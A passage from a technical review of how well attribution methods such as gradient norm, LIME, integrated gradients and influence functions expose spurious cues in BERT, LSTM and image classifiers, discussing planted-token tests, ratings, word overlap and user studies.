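| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 / 0.99 / 0.70 | 0.58 / 0.64 / 0.50 | 0.71 / 0.61 / 0.47 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.79 / 0.28 / 0.36 | 0.27 / 0.47 / 0.46 | 0.14 / 0.27 / 0.18 |
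| LIME, 100 maskings | 0.89 / 0.91 / 0.67 | 0.80 / 0.62 / 0.54 | 0.71 / 0.44 / 0.51 |
| LIME, 1,000 maskings | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.98 | 0.87 / 0.75 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.70 / 0.75 |
| LIME, 3,000 maskings | 0.98 / 0.99 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.77 / 0.59 | 0.77 / 0.71 / 0.78 |

The gradient norm found nearly all the planted tokens, although it is one of the least compute-intensive methods and some researchers had dismissed it because it has no sign. Its mean rank was 1 for single tokens and 2 for the other shortcuts, the best possible values after rounding. The L1 norm did equally well.

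LIME found single tokens almost as reliably once it had 1,000 maskings, but it often missed one token of a pair. For the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews, its precision with 3,000 maskings was 0.77, but its mean rank was 97 because the tokens it missed were usually far down the list.

Results from integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For the ordered pair in SST2 sentences, precision was 0.71 with mask tokens, 0.31 with zero vectors and 0.14 with padding tokens. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 hardly helped. Explaining probabilities instead of logits made results with the mask baseline worse in every setting, lowering precision for single tokens in comments, for example, from 0.70 to 0.28.

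### A different order for the LSTM

Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on an LSTM, and the methods came out in a very different order. These are averages over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut:

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 maskings | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.82 |

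On the LSTM, the gradient norm typically found one token of a pair and missed the other, and its precision was between 0.50 and 0.56 on all six two-token tests. Gradient times input found every single-token shortcut, but its precision for the token-in-context shortcut in full reviews was only 0.35. So a method that works perfectly on a simple shortcut can do badly on a slightly more complex one, even in the same kind of model.

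Of these four methods, only LIME did about equally well on both models, so it is a reasonable choice for someone who can't run the protocol on their own model. However, it requires running the model a thousand or more times per text. Bastings and colleagues recommend using the gradient norm for BERT and repeating the protocol for every new combination of task and model.

They suggest that the gradient norm works better on BERT because residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, make the gradients less noisy. They didn't test this explanation.

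### Why integrated gradients matched gradient times input

With BERT, integrated gradients from a zero baseline had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine settings, and the mean ranks never differed by more than 1. The number of steps and the choice between logits and probabilities made no difference. Bastings and colleagues conclude that one step from the zero baseline is as good as a thousand, but they don't explain why. The explanation below is an inference from BERT's design that they didn't test.

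TransformerLens' *Hooked Transformer Bert Embed Component*, a page of software documentation, describes how BERT applies layer normalization to the sum of the token, position and segment embeddings. For a vector x whose components have mean μ and variance σ², this computes

LN(x) = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling x doubles both x − μ and σ, so the result stays the same except for the small effect of ε.

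Now assume that Bastings and colleagues computed the scores at the summed vectors, which are what layer normalization receives. They don't say whether their vectors included the position embeddings, and the argument needs this assumption. Then for every α > 0,

f(αx₁, …, αxₙ) = f(x₁, …, xₙ).

Differentiating both sides with respect to α at α = 1 gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∇ᵢf = 0.

This is Euler's theorem for functions that don't change when their input is rescaled. Layer normalization treats each position separately, so rescaling a single token's vector also leaves the output unchanged, and xᵢ · ∇ᵢf = 0 for every token. Gradient times input is therefore close to zero for all tokens, however much the model relies on them.

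Differentiating with respect to xᵢ instead gives

∇ᵢf(αx) = ∇ᵢf(x) / α.

Every point on the path from the zero baseline has the form αx, so the gradients along it are multiples of the gradient at the input. With m steps, their average is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) times that gradient, or about 5.2 times for 100 steps and 7.5 times for 1,000. This multiplies every score by the same positive number, so the ranking doesn't change. The small remainders left by ε also grow by nearly the same factor for every token.

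The output is constant along the path too, which explains why logits and probabilities gave the same results. With a mask baseline, the path mixes two different vectors, so the output changes and the argument doesn't apply.

Other researchers have proved the central step. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, showed that when gradient times input passes backwards through layer normalization, the total shrinks by the factor

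1 − σ² / (σ² + ε).

If ε is a millionth of σ², only about a millionth of the total remains. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024) proved in *LibraGrad* that the remainder goes to zero as ε does.

Scores close to zero do not easily explain why gradient times input ranked the single planted token first in 29% to 59% of texts, when a random order would do so in at most 6%. The mean ranks suggest that when the token did not rank first, it tended to rank near the bottom. In IMDB reviews, precision was 0.59 and mean rank was 106, so the planted token's average rank in the other 41% of reviews was about 257. These reviews average a little over 200 tokens, or somewhat more after BERT splits rare words, so the missed tokens must have been near the bottom. The same calculation for SST2 sentences gives a rank of about 23, also near the bottom. The pattern is less clear for Wikipedia comments.

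The planted token usually seems to have got either the highest score or one of the lowest. This would make sense if the remainder grows in size with the gradient, which was large for planted tokens, but can be positive or negative. If so, sorting tokens by the absolute value of their scores might have found many more of the shortcuts.

Layer normalization can also explain the poor results for the mean of the gradient, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues had used with BERT. Adding the same number to every component of x leaves x − μ unchanged, so the output doesn't change. The components of each token's gradient must then sum to zero, which makes their mean zero too. This holds for the token embeddings as well as the summed vectors, because both have the same gradient. If this is the explanation, the scores that Bastings and colleagues ranked were mostly rounding errors. Consistent with this,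 switching from logits to probabilities changed the precision of the mean by up to 0.04, although it shouldn't affect the ranking.

A completeness check should reveal the problem with the zero baseline. Nearly all of the change in the output happens very close to the baseline, where σ is about as small as √ε. Because 1,000 evenly spaced steps skip that region, the scores would sum to much less than the difference between the two outputs.

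Ali et al. and Mehri et al. both propose treating the denominator √(σ² + ε) as a constant when computing gradients. This prevents the cancellation without adding computation, but neither group tested it on planted text shortcuts. In many decoders, a residual path carries the embeddings around the first normalization, so the exact cancellation derived here for BERT need not occur.

### Other tests with known answers

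In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) also changed the data so that they would know what the model used, but they gave the beer reviews random labels so that the original text could not predict them. They then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in reviews labeled negative, so that only the articles predicted the label.

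An LSTM with attention learned this shortcut and was over 97% accurate. Articles received 8.6% of its attention and made up 7.9% of the words, so someone looking at the attention weights would have had almost no reason to suspect that the model relied on them.

In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review predicted the label. When these were in the first half, one model put all its attention on them. But Zhou and colleagues trained ten more models, and across all eleven, the predictive articles received an average of 15.9% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. All the models were over 97% accurate, so accuracy could not be used to tell which ones had informative attention weights.

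They also tested rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text using only those words. When all articles predicted the label, these models selected them almost perfectly, with one exception. In the harder version, the models also selected articles that predicted nothing. A rationale model can only use the words it selects, but it may not use all of them.

For images, Zhou and colleagues planted artifacts such as watermarks and blurring in bird photos. SHAP did best of five methods, but it assigned only 69% of its attribution to artifact regions covering 40% of the image. The correct share was nearly 100%. Methods often located a watermark better when it was present than when a model based its prediction on its absence.

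Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, found a similar difference inside GPT-2. They applied SHAP to features from a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal vectors into more interpretable parts. SHAP identified the affected features with an AUROC of 0.792 when they inserted sentiment into a text, but only 0.520 when they deleted it (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

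If only toxic comments had a telltale token, a model could classify a comment as harmless because the token was missing, and a missing token has no attribution score. Bastings and colleagues' shortcuts avoid this problem because each label has its own token or token order.

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, used a much larger model, Google's open 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, to build classifiers for pairs of images and texts. In one dataset of handwritten digits and text records, a small marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0, and a line beginning "Site:" indicated the label. Each shortcut appeared in 2% of the examples. In a dataset of radiology studies, a hospital marker in 6% of the images indicated an abnormal result.

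Hasić and colleagues tested each shortcut on inputs where the other evidence contradicted it. The classifiers followed the digit marker in 83% of cases, the site line in 77% and the hospital marker in 97%. They then kept only the inputs where the classifier had followed the shortcut. This is a useful addition to the protocol because a model can learn a shortcut without using it every time.

They measured how well each method located the shortcut by dividing the overlap between the highlighted region and the true one by their combined area, so a perfect match scores 1:

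| Method | Digit marker | Site line | Hospital marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| EAGLE | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Counterfactual Modality Attribution | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

EAGLE searches for parts of the input that are sufficient and necessary for the output. Counterfactual Modality Attribution, Hasić and colleagues' own method, uses generative models to propose edits to the image and the text until the prediction changes. It then runs the classifier on the four combinations of original and edited inputs to work out how much the image, the text and their interaction contributed.

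The text comparison somewhat favours this method, because it edits whole lines and the planted shortcut was exactly one line. A method that assigned all attribution to the informative word in the line would score lower but be just as useful to a developer.

The method also flags predictions that depend on the image or the text to an unusual degree. At a threshold meant to flag about 10% of ordinary inputs, it caught all of the image shortcuts but only 73.8% of the site lines. The evaluation was small, with at most 15 examples of each kind of digit input and 10 of each kind of radiology input. Hasić and colleagues warn that the method can miss a common shortcut because it compares each prediction with the classifier's usual behaviour.

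### How far the result reaches

According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Bastings and colleagues' protocol is valuable because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which words marked by people can't. This seems right for the single-token shortcut, but the checks are incomplete for the other two types.

Every text in the synthetic test set contains the complete shortcut. A model would therefore still get 100% if it used only "zeroa" and "onea" and ignored the context token, or if it found the first token of an ordered pair and ignored the second. Training texts that contain only one token of a pair discourage this, but neither check measures accuracy on such texts. If the LSTM did ignore one token, a precision of 0.50 would be correct.

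Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, make this objection to planted data in general. They trained an image classifier on data where objects in the centre and at the edge both mattered, and it got 100% on the training data using only the objects at the edge. They therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they know exactly what it computes. However, such networks may represent trained language models poorly.

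Precision and rank are also limited because they only cover texts in which the planted tokens determine the label, so a method that gave high scores to every unfamiliar token would do perfectly. The gradient norm could plausibly do this, because layer normalization makes a token's gradient larger when its vector is shorter. Halving the vector doubles the gradient without changing the output. If the invented tokens had short vectors, this would have raised their scores. Bastings and colleagues could test this by scoring "zeroa" in texts where it appears alone and should have no effect.

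They also trained each model only once. But the gradient norm worked well on all nine BERT models, so luck is unlikely to explain its lead over gradient times input. Smaller differences are less certain, especially since Zhou and colleagues' attention results varied so much between runs.

The planted cues were probably easier to detect than most real ones. They predicted the label perfectly, while "nobody" or "sleeping" in an inference dataset is only one weak sign among many. They also had no other meaning, whereas a real cue such as a rating may be related to the rest of the review. A model that combines many weak cues may not rely on any one token enough for that token to get the top attribution score.

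All the tasks were in English and had two labels, and BERT dates from 2018. Bastings and colleagues say that larger or deeper models may give different results, and that abstract shortcuts, such as the overlap between two sentences, need separate tests.

Finally, the researchers knew which tokens to look for, and how many. A developer would be suspicious of "zeroa" at the top of a ranking, but could overlook "the" even if it ranked highly in many texts. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2022) combine scores from a whole dataset and group similar examples, because reading highlighted texts one at a time is tedious and doesn't show general patterns.

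## Ratings, word overlap and punctuation in real datasets

Real datasets don't come with a list of their spurious cues, so testing attribution on them requires a cue that someone has already found or an experiment that confirms a new one. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used both, with BERT classifiers for film reviews, inference pairs, tweets and yes/no questions. They compared ordinary attribution scores, which describe the text being classified, with a method for finding cues in the training data. Some of their experiments appear only in the first version of the paper, from 2021. The figures below come from the published 2022 version unless noted.

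### Tracing a prediction to training examples

The method builds on influence functions, which Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted from statistics. An influence function estimates how a prediction would change if one training example counted slightly more in training. Let L(z, θ) be the loss, which is high when a model with weights θ predicts the label of example z badly. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The influence of training example z on test text t is then

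I(z, t) = ∇L(t, θ) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ),

where the derivatives are with respect to the weights, and the loss for t uses the label that the model predicted. The product H⁻¹∇L(z, θ) estimates how extra weight on z would move the model's weights, up to a sign. The dot product estimates what that would do to the prediction for t. If the influence is positive, removing z should make the model less confident.

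The theory assumes a strictly convex loss, and BERT's isn't. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) therefore checked the estimates by retraining. Removing the 10% of training examples with the most positive influence lowered the model's confidence by an average of 6.0% for sentiment and 11.6% for inference. Removing a random 10% lowered it by 1.7% for sentiment and barely changed it for inference. So the estimates identify groups of examples that affect the model's confidence, but the test gives little evidence about any single example.

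They are also slow. Scoring 10,000 training examples for one test text took about ten minutes on one GPU, even with most of BERT's layers frozen. Later methods avoid computing H⁻¹. For example, *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) describes TracIn, which sums the dot products of the two loss gradients at several points during training.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues used two substitutes that take less compute. Relative influence (RIF) keeps training examples with unusually large gradients from dominating every list. They computed it only for BERT's last layer. Euclidean similarity ranks training examples by how close their vectors in the model are to the test text's vector.

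### From examples to tokens

A list of influential reviews still leaves the reader to guess what they have in common. The combined method, which Pezeshkpour and colleagues call training-feature attribution, goes further:

1. Rank the training examples by their influence on the prediction.
2. Take those at the two ends of the ranking, such as the top and bottom 10%.
3. Score the tokens in these examples, for instance by the gradient of I(z, t) with respect to each token's embedding.
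4. Show the examples with their top tokens highlighted, or count which tokens come top most often.

One variant replaces the token scores with a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per word. It learns to distinguish the most influential examples from the least influential, and the words with the highest weights form the list.

The combined method can find a cue that the test text doesn't contain, so its scores don't directly identify which tokens of the test text the model used. The procedure therefore ends by editing the validation data to check whether the suspected cue changes the outputs.

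Researchers have also started to score training tokens for large language models. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) scores each training token by the absolute difference in its log-probability between updated copies of the model. Its examples concern facts and writing style. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) uses token scores to explain why redundant text and distractors make it harder to find the right training documents.

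### Ratings in film reviews

For the film-review test, Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and tested it on 100 reviews that all contained a rating. They first edited the ratings to see whether the model used them:

| Edit | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|
| Remove the rating | 9% |
| Replace it with 10 minus the rating | 34% |
| Set it to 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones | 38% |

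Removing the rating had little effect, presumably because the prose alone was usually enough, as in the min(1, a + b) model. But when the rating contradicted the prose, the model changed its prediction in over a third of reviews. A developer who tested the model only by deleting ratings would have badly underestimated its reliance on them.

They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the five top tokens for a review:

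| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.7% |
| Gradient | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 78% |
| Similarity, then gradient | 84% |
| Similarity, then integrated gradients | 53% |
| Similarity, then logistic regression | 99% |
| RIF, then gradient | 98% |
| RIF, then integrated gradients | 78% |
| RIF, then logistic regression | 48% |

Ordinary integrated gradients did well here, outperforming two of the six combined variants. The best combined variants were nearly perfect, but a developer looking for an unknown cue couldn't tell in advance which variant to use. Simple word counts also gave a hint, because when Pezeshkpour and colleagues ranked tokens by their pointwise mutual information with the label, one of the top five for the whole dataset was a number.

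Ratings were in the top five much more often than inverting them flipped a prediction, so a high score on "4/10" is a poor guide to whether changing the rating would change the label. The two results are compatible because a rating can contribute to a prediction without being able to reverse it. Every test review had a rating, so the percentages don't show how often the methods would list numbers for reviews without one. This matters most for the combined method, which takes its tokens from other reviews.

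### Why word overlap escapes a list of scores

An attribution method can highlight a rating, which is only a few tokens, but word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis is harder to highlight. Overlap is a strong sign of entailment in ordinary training data, as counts by McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed in 2019. They built a test set called HANS to find out whether inference models rely on this overlap. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from their premises.

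Consider a toy model that outputs 1, for "entailment", if every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and 0 if not. It gets this HANS pair right:

- Premise: The lawyers saw the professor behind the bankers.
- Hypothesis: The lawyers saw the professor.

Removing a word from the hypothesis does not change the output, because the remaining words still occur in the premise. Removing "lawyers", "saw" or "professor" from the premise lowers the output to 0. These three premise words therefore get a score of 1, and all the others get 0.

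The scores are faithful, but they don't show which rule the model uses. A model that based its output on who saw whom would also need "lawyers", "saw" and "professor" in the premise, so it could get the same scores. Other methods might highlight both copies of each word, but the scores still wouldn't show that the model was matching them. Reversing the hypothesis to "The professor saw the lawyers" would distinguish the two models, because the toy model would still output 1.

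This is the main reason Han and colleagues recommend looking at training data. One of their HANS examples had the premise "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" and the hypothesis "The secretary encouraged the manager". The model correctly predicted entailment. The most influential training examples were on unrelated topics, such as one that paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", but in each of them the hypothesis reused words from its premise. This reuse is easier to see across several training examples than within one test pair, because the examples differ in most other ways.

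Han and colleagues also argue from an experiment that token scores are less suitable for inference than for sentiment. For sentiment, training examples that contained the test text's top-scored token tended to have more influence on the prediction. For inference, the trend was the opposite. They then removed one token from the test text and checked how many of the most influential 0.1% of training examples stayed on the list:

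| Token removed | Sentiment | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Most positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |
| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Han and colleagues expected the token with the most positive score to matter most, but on the inference task it didn't. Tokens with extreme scores of either sign still mattered far more than tokens with median scores, so the size of a score was informative even when its sign wasn't. They used gradient times input on BERT, a combination that often missed even a single planted token in Bastings and colleagues' tests. The unexpected result may therefore reflect this method's problems with BERT rather than a limit of all token scores. The argument from the toy model doesn't depend on this experiment.

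### Measuring overlap in the training examples

To quantify the pattern, Han and colleagues plotted each training example's influence against the share of its hypothesis words that occur in its premise. If the model relies on overlap, examples with very positive and very negative influence should both have high overlap, making the plot U-shaped. They fitted a quadratic curve and used the coefficient of the squared term as the measure, with zero indicating no U shape.

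The average coefficient for overlap was 0.0033 for HANS pairs and 0.00065 for 50 ordinary MultiNLI pairs, so overlap seemed to matter less in natural text. When the researchers added a negation to entailed HANS hypotheses, the overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053 and the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027, so the two cues apparently competed.

However, the coefficient was almost the same for HANS pairs that the model labelled as entailed (0.00328) and those it labelled as not entailed (0.00330). Han and colleagues conclude that the model still detected the overlap in the second group. If so, the measure doesn't show whether the model relied on the cue in a given prediction. They also say that a cue's presence in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient to show that the model exploited it.

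Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested their combined method on HANS pairs that the model wrongly labelled as entailed. A method succeeded if the top token it found in the training examples appeared in both the premise and the hypothesis of the example it came from.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random | 16.7% |
| RIF, all tokens weighted equally | 32.0% |
| RIF, then gradient | 37.9% |
| RIF, then integrated gradients | 39.5% |
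| Similarity, then gradient | 71.6% |
| Similarity, then integrated gradients | 80.9% |

With RIF, choosing the training examples nearly doubled the success rate, but scoring their tokens added only 6 to 8 points. There is no figure for similarity with equally weighted tokens, so it isn't clear how much the token scores contributed to the 80.9%. The best variant here was also among the worst at finding ratings (53%).

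The high rates for similarity may partly reflect how the method works. HANS pairs have complete overlap, so training pairs with similar vectors may well have a lot of overlap too, even if the classifier makes little use of it. Running the same test on a model that doesn't rely on overlap would measure this effect. The researchers also knew which pattern to count, while someone who sees only highlighted words still has to notice that each one occurs twice.

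### Dialect, punctuation and "white" in tweets

In the hate-speech experiments, the researchers looked for cues that nobody had reported. They sampled 5,000 tweets for training and 1,000 each for validation and testing from a set of 25,000 labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Sap and colleagues had previously found that toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to tweets in African-American Vernacular English.

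In the first version of the paper, Pezeshkpour and colleagues imitated this dialect by replacing words, for example using "da" for "the" and "wit" for "with". The edits changed the prediction from non-toxic to toxic for 14.2% of the non-toxic tweets they were applied to. On these misclassified tweets, integrated gradients and similar scores highlighted "yo", "da" and "wit", while the combined method highlighted insults, exclamation marks and full stops. On correctly classified tweets, the combined method's top tokens included ";", "#" and "&".

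They checked both findings by editing the misclassified tweets. Replacing exclamation marks and full stops with semicolons corrected 30% of the predictions, and changing the dialect words back corrected 84%. The 84% is weak evidence, since this edit mostly undid the one that had caused the errors. The 30% is more informative, but the replacement also added semicolons, which the method had linked to non-toxic tweets. The result therefore doesn't show whether the exclamation marks, the full stops or the lack of semicolons mattered. Imitating the dialect also involved adding "yo yo yo!" to tweets, so some of the exclamation marks came from the researchers.

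The semicolons may come from how the tweets were stored. Web pages represent quotation marks and emoji with codes that begin with "&#" and end with ";". If such codes are more common in non-toxic tweets, a classifier could use them as a shortcut that few developers would think to look for.

In the published version, masking the token "white" flipped 33.3% of predictions, compared with 1.8% for masking a random token. That is a large effect for the mention of a group, which shouldn't by itself make a tweet toxic. Masking other adjectives or nouns would have been a stricter control, because a random token is often a word like "the" or "to", which rarely affects any classifier.

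### Question structure and shared locations

BoolQ contains yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that when BERT answered a question wrongly, the most influential training questions often had the same form. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is that basil the same as sweet basil?". For 50% of the test questions containing the word "same", the logistic regression gave that word one of its ten highest weights.

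They then rewrote the test questions as "Is X and Y the same?", which should not change any answers, but 10% of the predictions flipped. When they instead used "Is X different from Y?", which should reverse every answer, only 23% flipped.

The second result shows a serious fault but doesn't show that the model relied on the form "Is X the same as Y?". A model that ignored the difference between "same" and "different" would also keep most of its answers. The first rewrite is ungrammatical, which could explain some of its flips. Pezeshkpour and colleagues add that this question form isn't associated with either label in the data, so it doesn't meet their own definition of an artifact. This seems right, so the method found something worth testing here but not a spurious cue.

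In an experiment in the first version of the paper, BERT also had to decide whether statements about people, such as "Sam Mendes is married to Rachel Weisz", were true. Integrated gradients gave high scores to uninformative words such as "is" and "to", but the combined method listed "California", "Perth" and "Rome". The researchers guessed that the model relied on a shared location to predict marriage, so they added the same location to both names in false statements.

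| Statements | Accuracy on marriages | Accuracy on children |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| With a random shared location | 43.6% | 34.8% |
| With a shared location from the combined method | 41.9% | 30.4% |

The guess was useful, although the choice of places hardly mattered. The table doesn't show whether the phrase had to be a place. Adding any shared phrase might have had a similar effect, because it would make the names overlap.

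### The dispute over averaging

The first version also reported a test with single tokens planted in SST2, where the scores ranked the planted token first only 12–13% of the time. Bastings and colleagues attribute this low rate to how Pezeshkpour and colleagues reduced each token's gradient to one number, by averaging its components, which can cancel out, as shown above. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the average because, unlike the L2 norm, it has a sign.

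Averaging probably did hurt, since in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT the average found 41% of single planted tokens, while the gradient norm found 99%. But 41% is about three times the share the average found in the disputed experiment, so something else must have differed too, perhaps the planted tokens or the training. For integrated gradients, Bastings and colleagues used the dot product and didn't test averaging.

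The published version leaves out the SST2 experiment, but its appendix still describes averaging. The 64% and 78% figures for ratings may therefore understate what gradients and integrated gradients can do. The same criticism applies to variants of the combined method that use gradients, because layer normalization should make the average close to zero there too.

RIF with gradients still found ratings for 98% of the reviews, which is surprising. This may be because tokens are counted across 1,000 reviews (the top and bottom 10% of 5,000), so a number can reach the top five overall even if it comes first in only some of the reviews that contain it. The variants with logistic regression don't use token gradients, so averaging can't have affected them.

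### Comparing scores with word counts

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for shortcuts without naming a cue in advance. They compared integrated gradients with word statistics for MultiNLI and for FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against evidence. For each word w and label y, they computed the local mutual information,

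p(w, y) · log [p(y | w) / p(y)].

The first factor favours common words. For each label, they called the 5% of words with the highest values the "head". It consisted mostly of function words, punctuation, numbers and negations. They then checked how often the highest-scored words of a training example were in the head:

| Dataset | Top word | Either of the top two | Any of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
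| MultiNLI | 25.3% | 51.3% | 66.0% |
| FEVER | 10.8% | 26.9% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues conclude that the models strongly prefer head words, but the table is weak evidence for this. The head contains 5% of the distinct words, but these are common words that make up a much larger share of any text, so a randomly chosen word would often be in the head too. The order of the scores doesn't add much evidence. On MultiNLI, the top word was in the head 25% of the time. When it wasn't, the second word was in the head 35% of the time, and when neither was, the third word was in the head 30% of the time. If the model strongly preferred head words, one would expect the top word to have the highest rate.

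A second finding is more convincing. The highest-scoring word was in the hypothesis for 76% of entailed pairs, 95% of contradictions and 96% of neutral pairs. This fits the earlier evidence that the hypothesis alone is often enough to predict the label. However, Du and colleagues computed the scores from BERT's output vectors rather than its input embeddings. Each output vector contains information from the whole pair, so a high score at a word in the hypothesis may partly reflect the premise.

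They used the scores to train models that rely less on shortcuts. Each training example gets a shortcut degree b between 0 and 1, which combines two signs:

- One of its two top-scored words is in the head.
- Its scores after the first round of training are similar to its final scores, which suggests that the model learned the example early.

A first model, the teacher, predicts label probabilities pⱼ. The method raises each to the power 1 − b and rescales them to sum to 1. With b = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.83, 0.08 and 0.08, and with b = 1 all three become equal. A second model learns from a mixture of these softened probabilities and the true labels, so it is trained toward less confident predictions when a shortcut is present.

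| Training | MultiNLI | Hard MultiNLI pairs | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.20% | 75.38% | 52.17% |
| With shortcut degrees | 84.39% | 77.12% | 58.03% |
| With shortcut degrees assigned at random | 84.18% | 73.66% | 55.28% |

The control, which assigned shortcut degrees at random, produced about half of the gain on HANS, so that part came from softening the probabilities rather than from identifying the right examples. On the hard pairs, the control lowered accuracy, while the real shortcut degrees raised it. The scores and word counts together therefore contained information about which examples encouraged shortcuts.

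The new training had a limited effect on a planted shortcut. Du and colleagues put a quotation mark before the hypothesis in 10% of the entailment examples, then added it to every test pair. An ordinary model labelled every test pair as entailment. After the new training, the model got 30% of the contradictions and 18% of the neutral pairs right.

*Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses influential training examples for the same purpose. The method penalizes a model when training examples that share a spurious cue with a text influence the model's prediction for that text more than examples with the same label that lack the cue. In one test, BERT had to tell short sentences from long ones, and a word at the start matched the label in 90% of the training sentences but only half of the test sentences. Influence tuning raised test accuracy from 76.0% to 80.5%, compared with 85.0% for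 a model trained without the misleading word. The method can only remove shortcuts that a developer has already found, because someone has to mark which training examples contain the cue.

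## Cues that nobody told the user to look for

In most of the tests above, the researchers knew which tokens should score highest, but a developer with a new model has to notice the cue without being told what to look for. Most experiments on whether people can do this use images, where the methods score pixels or regions and display the scores as a heatmap.

In an early, encouraging experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photos in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier got two wrong, a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At first, 12 students mentioned snow as something the classifier might use, and 10 trusted the classifier. After seeing the same photos with LIME's highlights, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it.

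The highlights probably helped, but the task was easy. Both of the model's mistakes suggested that it was relying on snow, and nearly half of the students had thought of snow without the highlights. Some of the improvement may also have come from looking at the photos twice.

### Backgrounds of sky and bamboo

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put all birds in front of sky and all dogs in front of a bamboo forest. A classifier trained on these images was 97% accurate on skies and bamboo forests without animals, so it had learned to classify by background.

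One study compared the heatmaps of 15 attribution methods with two targets, using structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look (identical images score 1). The first target marks the whole background and nothing on the animal. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 on it, and two scored below 0.08. The second target weights the background by the heatmap that the same method produces for the background alone. High scores are easier to get on this target because it is partly the method's own output, and all the methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. The two that did worst on the first target scored 0.89 and 0.98 on the second.

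They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photos of dogs, the predicted breeds and the heatmaps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. These are the median ratings:

| Heatmap | Normal model | Model that relies on backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
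| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

Most participants said that the heatmap for the model that relied on backgrounds hadn't highlighted what they expected, but some still recommended the model. They rejected models with other faults more firmly, mainly because those models predicted the wrong breeds. Judging a model by its labels makes shortcuts harder to find, since a model that uses one may give the right label for as long as the cue matches it. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people might rely less on the labels in a task they know nothing about.

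### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In a second study, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it matters that the user knows the cue. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photos of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a text tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background to one class as the cue. For example, they put a hospital's tag on the hand X-rays of children just before puberty.

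To check that a model used the cue, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. If over 85% of these moved to the cue's class, they counted the model as relying on the cue. A normal model had to stay below 10% for every cue and class. They then compared heatmaps in three ways:

- **Known cue:** They gave the model that relies on the cue an image containing it, and compared the heatmap with one that marks only the cue. High similarity is good.
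- **Unknown cue:** They gave this model and a normal model an image *without* the cue. High similarity is bad, because the faulty model's heatmap then looks normal.
- **False alarm:** They gave both models an image with the cue. High similarity is bad, because the heatmap then looks much the same whether or not the model uses the cue.

The table gives the range across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

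| Comparison | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Unknown cue | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

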